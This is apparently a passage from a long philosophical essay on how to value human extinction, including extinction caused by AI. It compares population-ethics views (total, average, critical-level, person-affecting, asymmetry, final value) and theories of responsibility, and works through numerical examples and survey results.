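S could also be negative without any AI successors if the human future would contain more suffering than good. An essay from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, notes that giving high priority to preventing extinction assumes that survival and space settlement have a highly positive expected value. The essay collects arguments about that assumption.

One argument for pessimism is that the worst experiences seem more intense than the best ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an evolutionary explanation. In a few minutes, an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing, but it can't gain nearly as much, so terrible pain was more useful than extreme joy. This explanation applies to evolved animals, but engineers could in principle design minds whose joy is as intense as the worst pain. The paper also predicts that far more people will try to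 create good than to create suffering for its own sake.

Suffering could be a by-product, however. People keep billions of animals in factory farms because it makes meat cheaper, not because they want the animals to suffer. A civilisation that used digital workers without caring about them could cause suffering in the same way, on a much larger scale.

A few numbers show how easily the sign can change. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the future is worth 10^30 good lives and a 10% chance that it contains just as many bad ones:

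- If a bad life is as bad as a good life is good, the average is 0.9 × 10^30 − 0.1 × 10^30 = 8 × 10^29.
- If a bad life is ten times as bad as a good life is good, the average is 0.9 × 10^30 − 0.1 × 10^31 = −10^29.

In the second case, the average is positive only if the chance of the bad future is below one in 11, or about 9%. No one can say with confidence whether that chance is 5% or 15%, or whether ten is the right multiple.

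The sign of survival's expected value is even more sensitive to tiny probabilities for people who think that goodness has an upper limit. Many would say that a hundred billion happy people in a peaceful world is close to the best possible future, and that filling other star systems would add little. But a hell that fills many star systems seems far worse than a hell that fills one. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that the worst future is more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the best is above it. A chance of just over one in 10^22 of that worst future would then make the expected value of survival negative. The paper presents this as a problem for the idea of an upper limit.

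A negative value for the human future would still not make extinction by AI an improvement, because an AI's successors could suffer as well. Suppose the human future is worth −10^29, as in the second case above, and the AI's future −10^30. Then:

S = −10^29 − (−10^30) = 9 × 10^29

Extinction by AI would still be an enormous loss, even though extinction by an asteroid would count as a gain if it left no one to suffer. A contributor's Δp could be the same in both cases, so the cosmic figure must depend on the cause of extinction.

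## Whether people who would never exist count as a loss

Every value of S above 8 billion includes people who haven't been born and who never would be if humanity died out. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills 100%

Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that going from peace to 99% is the greater loss. He thought that going from 99% to 100% is very much worse, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last for as long as the Earth stays habitable. If all of that possible history lasted a day, the part so far would be a fraction of a second. The survivors of the 99% war could still continue that history.

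With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone else adds 80 million. If only deaths matter, killing the first 99% is 99 times as bad as killing the last 1%. But if a life that never starts counts as much as a death, killing the last 1% is worse once it prevents more than 7.84 billion future lives, which is fewer than are normally born in a century.

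This assumes the survivors recover quickly. If they start at 80 million and grow by 1% a year, they need about 460 years to get back to 8 billion. With a 20% risk of extinction per century, they have roughly a one in three chance of lasting that long, and the two losses are about equal. If the risk is low and future lives count in full, Parfit is right by a huge margin.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who care little about the sum of happiness would regret the lost achievements in science, art and moral progress, the greatest of which probably lie ahead. Only the utilitarians' reason gives a number that could serve as S.

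### How the public answers Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80%, to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most put no catastrophe first and 100% killed last, and these participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% killed or between 80% and 100% killed.

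The main study had 1,251 British participants, and a repeat had 855 Americans. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five versions:

- **Control:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people.
- **Zebras:** it kills 80% or 100% of zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** it kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- **Reminder:** the same as the control, with a paragraph asking people to consider the long-term consequences.
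- **Utopia:** if humanity survives, it has a very long future without war, crime or depression.

| Version | British who thought 80% to 100% was the greater difference | Americans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit's prediction was right, but the answers changed a lot with the wording, although the American result for sterilisation was not statistically distinguishable from the control. Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only the control or the utopia version, the shares were 37% for the control and 77% for utopia. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the shares were 86% and 95%.

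The researchers think that people focus on the immediate deaths unless something draws their attention to the future. In a blog post about the study, Schubert (2019) called people's views on extinction relatively unstable. That seems fair, though participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The utopia version is also hard to interpret because participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so those who changed their minds may have been thinking of that and not of happy lives.

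The majority answer in the control group also doesn't show that people give the future no weight. Killing 80% of people causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks extinction involves a further loss would still judge the first 80% worse unless they considered that further loss worse than 4.8 billion deaths.

The same team asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), close to the midpoint. The cosmic figure depends entirely on the assumption that the world does get better, and the survey supports that assumption only weakly.

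In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of people in their American and Chinese samples thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Another 6% to 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought neither. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. When Americans ranked eight issues by importance, they put extinction sixth on average, below healthcare and poverty but above transport.

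### The total view

On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, so each added good life makes it better. S is then the full generations figure, or the full cosmic figure if humanity could spread into space or into digital minds. Strictly, the total is of welfare, not lives, so a life half as good counts half as much.

The main argument for counting people who would never exist as a loss is that good lives are good things. Suppose some extra people exist, are glad to be alive, and make no one else worse off. It is hard to see what could be bad about this. In *Population axiology*, a survey of the main theories, Greaves finds it natural to think that more of a good thing is usually better.

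The hardest objection is what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The conclusion is that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes his original wording.

For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 10^12, while 10^15 people with a welfare of 0.01 each have a total of 10^13, ten times as much.

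The same calculation applies to the cosmic figure. A future on Earth with 10^16 lives, each with a welfare of 100, has a total welfare of 10^18, while a future with 10^30 digital minds, each with a welfare of 0.01, has a total of 10^28. On the total view, the digital future is ten billion times better, although hardly anybody would choose to live in it.

Defenders reply that it is very difficult to reject this conclusion without giving up something else that seems obvious. Parfit's own argument uses three populations:

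- **A:** a billion people with a welfare of 100.
- **A+:** the same billion people, plus another billion with a welfare of 40. Neither group knows that the other exists.
- **B:** two billion people with a welfare of 75.

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since the extra people have good lives and harm nobody. B seems better than A+, because each person in the worse-off half gains 35, each person in the better-off half loses only 25, and everyone ends up equal. It follows that B is not worse than A, yet many people, including Parfit, were inclined to think it is. If A+ is actually better than A, then B is better than A too. Repeating these steps with ever larger populations then leads to the conclusion that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than A.

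One way to block the argument is to deny that A and A+ are fully comparable. If A+ is neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good, then B needn't be better than A, and the chain of comparisons can't begin. But anyone who says this about A and A+ may have to say it about extinction and survival too, in which case S has no definite value.

Several philosophers have also proved impossibility theorems, which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. Greaves notes that each theorem includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, so someone who accepts the conclusion can reject that condition. This is a strong argument for the total view, but it only shows that the alternatives also have implications that are hard to accept, and people can still disagree about which are the hardest.

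### The average view

On the average view, an outcome is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and fits the idea that how well people live matters more than how many people there are.

Averaging welfare over everyone who ever lives measures the loss from extinction in points of average welfare, not in lives. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, including those now alive, and a full life has a welfare of 10. If each of the 8 billion people now alive loses half of that to extinction, the average falls to 9.6. If humanity survives instead and future people have a welfare of 20, the average ends up at almost exactly 20. The difference, S, is about 10.4 points, whether the future contains 10^16 people or 10^30.

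But if future people have a welfare of 9, survival brings the average down to about 9. Since that is less than 9.6, killing everyone now would be an improvement, even though every future life would have been good.

Parfit makes a similar objection with a case in which every nation dies out except the French, who are the best off. The average goes up, but calling this better is absurd. The average view can also favour adding miserable people rather than happy ones, an implication philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. In a population of ten billion people with welfare of 100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average by far less than adding a million people at 90.

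Some theorists compromise with a variable value theory, which works like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. In the version Greaves describes, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size that rises more and more slowly and never passes a fixed limit. If that limit corresponds to 10^12 lives, futures of 10^16 and 10^52 equally good lives each count for at most about 10^12. But the theory doesn't specify where the limit should be, and it still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion when the population is large, which is the case that matters here.

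### Critical-level views

On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level c. A life between zero and c is worth living for the person who has it, but adding it makes the world worse. If N is the number of future lives and w is their average welfare, then:

S = loss to people now alive + N × (w − c)

The loss to people now alive is the same as on the total view, because they exist whether or not humanity survives, and c is subtracted from each of them in both cases.

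With 10^16 future lives at a welfare of 10, the second part of S depends on c as follows:

| Critical level | Value of the future, in lives at a welfare of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 (the total view) | 10^16 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^15 |
| 9.9 | 10^14 |
| 12 | −2 × 10^15 |

The attraction is that a vast population with lives barely worth living is no longer better than a smaller one with excellent lives, because each barely worthwhile life lowers the total.

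But it is hard to choose a good value for c. If c is low, a huge population with welfare just above it still counts as better than any smaller one, which is nearly as repugnant as the original conclusion. Raising c makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse. With c at 5, adding 1,000 people at welfare 4 changes the total by −1,000, while adding ten people at −50 changes it by −550, so adding the ten people in agony counts as better.

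A defender can reply that any theory has to say which lives are good enough to be worth adding, and that lives slightly above a fairly high c would be good lives. That makes the low-c problem less serious, but it doesn't address the ten people in agony. Nobody has a method for measuring c, so unless future lives would be far above it, we can't reliably determine even the sign of S from critical-level views.

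### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's summary of this idea: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." A couple who decide not to have a child don't seem to wrong the child they might have had, since no one is deprived of anything. By the same reasoning, extinction wrongs only the people it kills, so S is about 8 billion.

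Most people would say that a happy life is good for the person who has it, which seems to imply that never existing would be worse for that person. The usual answer is that existence can be good for people without non-existence being bad for them, since there would be no one for it to be bad for. This is consistent as a claim about individuals, but it runs into problems when one tries to rank whole outcomes.

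The philosopher John Broome showed that adding a person can't always leave the world exactly as good as before. If it did, a world with an extra person at a welfare of 5 would be as good as the world without them, and so would a world with the same extra person at 100. The two worlds with the extra person would then be equally good, but the one in which the person has a welfare of 100 is obviously better.

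#### Treating different populations as incomparable

To avoid this contradiction, some philosophers hold that outcomes with different populations can't be compared at all. Extinction and survival always have different populations, since survival adds people whom extinction prevents. On this view, extinction is not worse than survival, even though it kills 8 billion people, and S has no value. Greaves objects that some outcomes with different populations are clearly better than others. For example, adding one person would surely make things worse if it turned everyone else's life from bliss into hell.

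A more moderate version allows some comparisons, but a neutral addition can then keep a real harm from making the outcome worse. A change that hurts an existing person is worse, but the same change combined with an added happy person may not count as worse, even though the addition was supposed to make no difference. Broome calls this the "greediness objection".

#### Only people who exist now

Presentism counts only people who exist at the time of the decision. It is the simplest way to get S = 8 × 10^9, and Bostrom used a similar restriction in his paper on when to launch superintelligence.

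The figure depends heavily on the date of extinction. At the current rate of about 62 million deaths a year, roughly 6.8 billion of today's people would still be alive in 20 years. If everyone died then, under presentism S would be 6.8 billion, which excludes all the children born in the meantime. If extinction came in 150 years, S would be zero. Many people would find both results unacceptable, including many who don't think never being born is a loss.

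Greaves' main objection to presentism, the view that only present people count, is that it implies a future in which everybody born from now on has a hellish life is as good as one in which they all have blissful lives. Presentism has few serious defenders, and she mentions no convincing reply.

#### Only people who will exist whatever we do

Necessitarianism counts people who exist in every outcome the decision-maker could choose. It improves on presentism by counting a child who will be born next year whatever the decision-maker chooses. For extinction in the near future, S is again about 8 billion.

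The problem is that who counts depends on the options available. Suppose a couple will certainly have a child and can choose whether to protect the child from a serious illness. The child exists either way, so protecting them is better. Now suppose the couple could also choose not to have the child. The child no longer exists in every outcome, so their illness stops mattering, and protecting them is no longer better than letting them get ill.

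Some philosophers accept that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on a third, and think this may be a strength. That might be reasonable when the third option affects what the parents owe the child, but it is hard to see why an option they don't take should make the child's illness unimportant.

#### Only people who actually exist

Actualism gives full weight to everyone who ever actually lives, past, present or future. Greaves considers it perhaps the most popular approach of this kind.

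The view that only actual people count gives two different values of S for extinction. If humanity dies out this century, people in later centuries are never actual, and the loss is about 8 billion lives. If humanity survives and 10^16 people follow, they are actual, and extinction would have been a loss of 10^16 lives. A contributor calculating expected harm doesn't yet know the outcome, so they can't tell which value to use. Greaves objects more generally that whether one outcome is better than another shouldn't depend on which one happens.

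### The non-identity problem

Person-affecting views also have trouble with people who will exist but whose identities depend on what we do. Parfit's essay *The Further Future* describes a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for two centuries. The riskier one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time, but then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands.

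The choice of policy also changes who is born. It affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. After two centuries, the victims of the catastrophe are people who would never have existed under the safe policy. If their lives were worth living despite the way they ended, the risky policy was not worse for them or for anyone else.

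If an act can be bad only if it is worse for someone, there was nothing wrong with choosing the risky policy. In a talk, Parfit called this clearly false. He thought that killing future people is just as bad when the same choice caused them to exist, which he named the No-Difference View. Parfit (2017) also rejected the implication that we would do nothing wrong if everyone chose to have no children and so ended human history, calling it "deeply mistaken".

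This affects S even for people who care only about deaths. Large decisions about AI, such as whether to build superintelligence in 2030 or 2050, would change nearly everyone's life and therefore which children are born. If an AI launched under one plan killed everyone in 2150, most of its victims would never have been born under another plan. On a strict person-affecting view, their loss would count as zero, while on the No-Difference View, their deaths would count like any others.

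But one can accept the No-Difference View without accepting the total view. On the No-Difference View, future victims matter as much as present ones when about the same number of people will exist either way. Extinction prevents people from existing and puts no one in their place, so one could agree with Parfit about the energy policy and still hold that an empty future is no loss. S could then rise above 8 billion only if more than 8 billion people were alive to be killed.

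Harm-minimisation theories are meant to repair the person-affecting idea. They rank outcomes by adding up how far each existing person's welfare falls short of the best that person could have had. Extinction ranks badly because 8 billion people lose the rest of their lives. Future people who never exist add nothing to the total.

The repair creates a new problem, because survival can now score worse than extinction. If 10^16 future people each had a life that was one part in a million worse than it could have been, their combined shortfall would equal 10^10 lives. That is more than the 8 billion lives lost in extinction, so extinction would count as better, even though all of the future people had excellent lives. The basic theory also can't explain what is wrong with the energy policy, since none of the victims could have been better off. Some versions solve this by matching people in one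 outcome with counterparts in another, but then the result depends on how people are matched.

### The asymmetry

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to have a life of nothing but pain, but far fewer think they have a duty to create happy children. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, the view that the misery a person would suffer is a reason not to create them, but the happiness they would enjoy is not a reason to create them. One argument for this view is that not creating a happy child leaves nobody with a complaint, whereas a miserable child would exist and have one.

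Under the simplest version, S is the number of present deaths minus the number of miserable lives that extinction prevents. If each miserable life is as bad as a death, then with 10^16 future lives on Earth:

S = 8 × 10^9 − (share of miserable lives × 10^16)

This is negative if more than one in 1.25 million future lives is miserable. The real share seems unlikely to be lower, since a much larger share of people live in terrible suffering today. So a principle that most parents would accept seems to imply that extinction would be an improvement, however happy nearly everyone else would have been.

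Mogensen argues in a working paper, which he draws on in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), that the asymmetry doesn't support the conclusion that people should stop having children. One possible reply to that conclusion is that happy lives can cancel out miserable ones even though they give no reason to create anyone. On this view, if the future contained far more happiness than misery, its value would be zero instead of negative, and S would return to 8 billion.

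This restores the ordinary verdict but weakens the original idea. If happy lives can cancel misery, adding them to a world that already contains some misery makes that world less bad, which looks like a reason to create them.

Anyone who accepts the asymmetry also has to explain why misery and happiness differ. If a miserable life can be bad for a person who would otherwise not exist, a happy life should be able to be good for such a person. David Benatar defends an extreme version of the asymmetry. He holds that coming into existence always harms people and that it would be better if there were no more people, a conclusion most people reject. On his view, every future life lowers the value of survival, though this doesn't mean that killing the people now alive would be harmless to them.

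### The value of humanity itself

Someone can also regret extinction without adding up anyone's welfare. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake, as many people think great works of art and natural wonders are.

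This would explain why the loss of the last 1% of people could be worse than the deaths alone suggest, even if no one has a duty to create happy people. It could also explain why happy AI successors wouldn't make up for human extinction, just as an equally good painting wouldn't make up for the destruction of a particular one that someone values.

The idea of final value gives no number of lives, however, because humanity is a single thing that either survives or doesn't, whether it has 8 billion members or 8 trillion. The value of preserving it needn't grow with its population or with the number of centuries it has left. S would be 8 billion deaths plus some further number of deaths, H, which the idea of final value doesn't determine.

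Parfit's comparison sets a lower limit on H, but no upper limit, for people who share his judgement. If they think that going from 99% of people killed to 100% is worse than going from peace to 99%, and their only reason besides the deaths themselves is the value of humanity, then H must exceed 7.84 billion deaths. That would put S above 15.8 billion, and one microdoom above 15,800 expected deaths. Someone who disagrees with Parfit could choose a much smaller H.

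It is also unclear what has to survive. The essay *‘Humanity’* argues that people usually seem to use the word to mean something like a corporate body, which can outlast its members, rather than all living humans. Frick leaves open what its survival would involve. If computers ran copies of human minds after the last biological human died, someone who valued human bodies and ways of life might think humanity was gone, while someone who valued its memories and ideals might think it had survived.

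Samuel Scheffler, in his Tanner Lectures, starts from the lives of people now alive. He argues that much of what we value now depends on other people living on after we die, which he calls "the afterlife". He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that a disaster will kill everyone else 30 days after they die.

Scheffler also uses an infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, like the one in the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper. According to London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, he expects people would feel "profound dismay" and their lives would lose much of their meaning. A cancer researcher might see little point in starting a project that would take 50 years. In the novel, people even lose interest in food, sex and nature. The lesson, according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that we are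 less egoistic than we think, because we value our own activities as part of something larger.

This is a prediction about psychology, and the sterilisation results are only indirect and mixed evidence for it. People already know that the Earth will become uninhabitable one day, yet few lose interest in their work because of it. Scheffler's argument is more convincing when the end is near than when it is a billion years away. Even if the end were near, people might find enough meaning in friendship, music or caring for one another to keep their lives worthwhile, though they could still be sad that nobody would come after them.

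If Scheffler is right, the loss falls on people who are alive, so it can't be anywhere near 10^16. Suppose that 8 billion people with 40 years left learned they were the last generation, and that knowing this took away a tenth of the value of each remaining year. The loss would equal 32 billion life-years, or 800 million deaths at 40 years each. The tenth is invented, since Scheffler gives no figure.

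Adding this loss of meaning to the 8 billion deaths would usually count the same years twice. If an AI kills everyone without warning, people lose those 40 years and have no time to find them less meaningful. The loss of meaning is a separate harm only if people expect extinction, and they could then suffer it even if extinction never happened. A contributor who made people expect extinction would share responsibility for that harm whatever S was.

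### What each view implies for S

The table assumes that extinction happens in the near future and leaves no AI successors whose welfare counts. "Future lives" means 5 × 10^10 to 10^16 lives under the generations figure and at least 10^30 under the cosmic figure.

| View | S |
|---|---|
| Total view | All future lives, adjusted for how good they are, including people now alive |
| Average view | No figure in lives. The loss is a change in average welfare and hardly depends on how many people the future holds |
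| Variable value theory | Future lives up to a limit that the theory doesn't specify |
| Critical-level view | Somewhat less than on the total view if future lives are well above the critical level, and possibly negative if they are below it |
| Different populations are incomparable | No figure at all, not even for the deaths |
| Only present people count | Up to 8 × 10^9, falling to zero if extinction comes after they have all died |
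| Only people who exist whatever we do count | About 8 × 10^9 |
| Only actual people count | About 8 × 10^9 if extinction happens, and all future lives if it doesn't |
| Harm minimisation | About 8 × 10^9, less any shortfall that future people would have suffered |
| Asymmetry, if happy lives can't cancel misery | 8 × 10^9 minus the miserable lives prevented, which is probably negative |
| Asymmetry, if happy lives can cancel misery | About 8 × 10^9, if the future would contain more happiness than misery |
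| Humanity has final value (Frick) | 8 × 10^9 plus an amount with no figure in lives |
| Present lives depend on successors (Scheffler) | 8 × 10^9 for a sudden extinction, and no figure in lives for the loss of meaning if people see it coming |

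## Which losses a contributor is responsible for

On the total view, a couple who decide not to have a happy child make the world worse than it would have been with that child, but few people would say they have wronged anyone. Similarly, a person can believe that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 or more lives and still think that someone who helps to cause it is responsible for far fewer.

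How bad an outcome is and what a person is responsible for are separate questions. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen gives two familiar reasons why people may not be obliged to bring about the best outcome. Doing so might require violating someone's rights. It might also demand too great a sacrifice, since people are allowed to give extra weight to their own lives and projects.

### The whole expected shortfall

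Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, don't accept either reason. They hold a contributor responsible for the whole expected shortfall, which is the difference between the expected results of what the contributor did and those of the best thing the contributor could have done. On the total view, with 10^16 future lives, one microdoom is an expected shortfall of 10 billion lives.

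Comparing a contributor with their best alternative can increase the total. If they could instead have been a safety researcher who averts 31 microdooms, the median in the 2023 forum post, they fall short by 32 microdooms, and a baker who could have made the same career change falls short by 31. By this measure, the baker's conduct is almost as bad as that of someone who helps to build the dangerous system, and few people would accept that as an account of blame. A consequentialist can reply that blame is itself an act, and that blaming AI workers may do more good than blaming bakers. That is reasonable, but then the right amount of blame no longer depends on Δp × S.

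Greaves and MacAskill try to reach a similar conclusion without assuming consequentialism. They argue that when enough value is at stake, rights and personal costs become insignificant, so people ought to do what is best. Mogensen rejects this using an example from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is stuck under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, which has an hour left. Many people think the staff should free him no matter how many viewers are watching.

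Mogensen argues that leaving Jones in pain is the better outcome if enough viewers would otherwise miss the match. He rejects the view that no number of small pleasures can outweigh Jones's pain. Sparing a large crowd a slightly milder pain would be better than sparing Jones his. Sparing an even larger crowd a pain slightly milder than that would be better still, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If each step is an improvement, so is the whole chain. But he argues that what people ought to do doesn't have to follow the same chain, so freeing Jones can still be right.

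This is a good objection to the general principle, but the losses in extinction are lives, not football matches. The example fits better if one looks at each person's chance of survival instead of the total. A contributor changes that chance by only one in a million, and Greaves and MacAskill recognise that someone might consider such a small chance trivial.

### Harms and withheld benefits

On a harm-based view, a person is responsible only for making people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Extinction harms the 8 billion people it kills, but not people who never exist. Kent had trouble saying who suffers the loss of future lives, and on this view nobody does. The contributor's expected harm is therefore 8,000 deaths, whether the future would have held 10^10 lives or 10^30.

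A harm-based view can hold the contributor responsible for the risk, even though the work kills nobody in almost every possible history. In the same way, a driver who speeds through a crowd and happens to miss everyone has still wronged the people she endangered.

Counting lost future lives as a benefit withheld rather than a harm done, as people sometimes do to defend the smaller figure, doesn't reduce S by much unless harms matter enormously more than benefits. If a harm counts ten times as much as a benefit of the same size, 10^16 lost future lives still count as much as 10^15 deaths, or 125,000 times the present-deaths figure. The 8 billion present deaths would be the larger loss only if a harm counted more than 1.25 million times as much as a benefit. Many people who would refuse to kill one person to save five would not refuse if it saved a million, which suggests they give harms less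 weight than that.

A better defence is that withholding a benefit usually leaves somebody without it. A person who doesn't get a loan is short of money, but people who are never born because of extinction don't exist to go without a life. If that is right, the harm-based view should give lost future lives no weight, instead of reduced weight.

The contributor also acts, while someone who never donates to asteroid research merely fails to help. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) separate the distinction between doing and allowing from the distinction between harming and benefiting. They use a case from Philippa Foot in which a driver hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must stop. Driving on would both kill one person and save five, so the belief that doing harm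 is worse than allowing it doesn't fully explain their judgement. They must also think reasons against harming are stronger than reasons for benefiting.

Blocking a benefit can be a harm even when declining to provide it is not. A man who refuses to feed a hungry neighbour withholds a benefit, but if he steals a food parcel that someone else has sent her, he harms her. Humanity's survival is more like the parcel, because it doesn't depend on the contributor's generosity. But the theft is a harm only because the neighbour exists and goes hungry. If a loss leaves nobody deprived, the fact that the contributor caused it by acting doesn't make it a harm.

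The loss of future generations can still matter to people now alive. A doctor who secretly sterilises a couple seriously wrongs them, even if the children they would have had can't complain. Likewise, someone who helps to cause extinction takes away living people's hopes for their descendants as well as their lives. A harm-based view can add this loss to the 8 billion deaths, but it is still a loss to 8 billion people, not to 10^16 or 10^30.

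Anyone who counts future lives as benefits can't dismiss them by saying that the contributor wasn't responsible for providing them. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you have a vial of medicine, which you could use to save one person or let someone else use to save five. You should clearly let the other person save the five. They conclude that people have as much reason to let others receive a benefit as to provide it themselves.

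### Who could complain

In Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and one must compare their objections individually instead of adding them up.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

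- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause psychological trauma.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. On this view, an AI that killed everyone would wrong 8 billion people, but the loss of later generations would add no further wrong except the distress of people who saw it coming. Her view also seems to imply that nobody would be wronged if everyone freely stopped having children and nobody suffered, a conclusion Parfit rejected.

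In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that people who never exist can't be harmed by not existing and have no claim to be born. But a contractualist who accepted claims to be born would have to treat them as very weak, because otherwise parents would wrong every child they could have had and didn't.

The philosopher Emma Curran shows that contractualism gives future people little protection even if they can complain just as living people can. She assumes that the same number of people will exist whatever we do, so her argument covers harming future people but not preventing their existence.

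*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a philanthropist named Arthur who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill a country of 100 million people. It would save 50 lives on average but improve each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million. Each patient's complaint is far stronger than any citizen's, so someone who doesn't add up different people's complaints must treat the patients.

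One could instead consider who would actually die. If 100 million people each have a separate 0.005% chance of getting a fatal disease, about 5,000 will get it, and each of them, whoever they turn out to be, has a strong complaint if nobody prevents it. But Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, points out that in most of the catastrophes that worry longtermists, everyone shares a single risk. If that risk is 0.005%, either nobody dies or all 100 million do, so there are 100 million complaints, each with only 0.005% of its full strength.

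The same reasoning eliminates the contributor's 8,000 expected deaths, since no possible outcome has 8,000 victims. Each living person can complain only about a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is about the average person's chance of dying from any cause in the next 68 minutes. The contributor could reply that a rule against the job would deprive them of their career, a much bigger loss. Curran's cases are about failing to protect people. Complaints about being put in danger may be stronger, but they would have to be far stronger for a one-in-a-million risk to outweigh the loss of a career.

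The contributor's reply is much less convincing when applied to everyone who does the same work. A principle that allows one person to take the job also allows the other 100,000, who together expose everybody to a 10% chance of death. Anyone exposed to that risk has a complaint strong enough to outweigh a contributor's interest in the career. If contractualists judged each contributor separately, any group could justify imposing a deadly risk by dividing it into small enough shares.

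Curran also considers whole programmes, to answer an objection to contractualism. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million people, and the government can either remove the danger or save one dying patient. Comparing complaints one at a time favours the patient, but it seems obvious that the government may protect the city. Curran replies that a large programme of disaster prevention will almost certainly save people eventually, so the government can justify the programme as a whole. She admits that this argument doesn't justify a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone. It would also justify a useless project if it were part of a successful programme. Blaming people for a whole industry has a similar problem, because the complaint against an AI laboratory would also apply to its cooks.

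She doubts that grouping projects could justify longtermist work on catastrophic risks, because each project changes the probabilities so little that it would take an impractical number of them. That may be true for philanthropists trying to influence the distant future, but it is less convincing for people who create a risk themselves. If the industry is responsible for a 10% risk, its members could remove it by stopping.

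### Duties without a victim

A contributor might also have duties that aren't owed to any particular victim. If humanity has final value, as Frick suggests, people may have a duty to preserve it. They might also owe something to past generations, who began work they couldn't finish. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 of a possible duty to complete humanity's "important business", though in the end he treated his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. It is hard to see how the dead could oblige the living to finish something the living never agreed to, but many people feel they would let earlier generations down if they allowed everything those generations built to disappear.

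Someone who ends humanity breaks such a duty once, however many people would have followed. But the duty could depend on how good the future would be. In a Queen's University abstract, the philosopher Owen Clifton notes that failing to postpone extinction seems terrible if it deprives us of a utopia but not if it deprives us of a dystopia, even though the dystopia may contain more total happiness. A duty to continue something worthwhile explains this better than total happiness does. Such a duty also makes contributing to extinction a more serious wrong.

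Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to argue that a better outcome can be a good reason to do something without making it a duty. Suppose a woman can have a child now, or wait and have a different child with a better life. It might be better to wait, but if she doesn't, the child she has can't complain, because that child would not otherwise exist. Mogensen concludes that she would be justified in waiting but isn't obliged to. In the same way, future lives could justify spending a great deal on preventing extinction without making it wrong to spend nothing.

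This is probably the clearest way to combine the total view with a smaller responsibility. It works best for people who merely fail to help. The woman endangers nobody, but the contributor adds to a risk of killing 8 billion people and needs to justify that.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that, on ordinary views about harm, counting all the harm that a person's acts eventually cause would forbid almost everything people do. Someone who wants to count all that harm because they think 8 billion is too small would face this objection.

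MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of driving to the supermarket for milk. The trip slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child affects other people, including when they have children, and the changes spread. MacAskill and Mogensen say that someone who alters 700,000 days of other people's lives has probably changed a conception. They assume one child per lifetime of about 27,000 days, so altering far fewer than 700,000 days should be enough.

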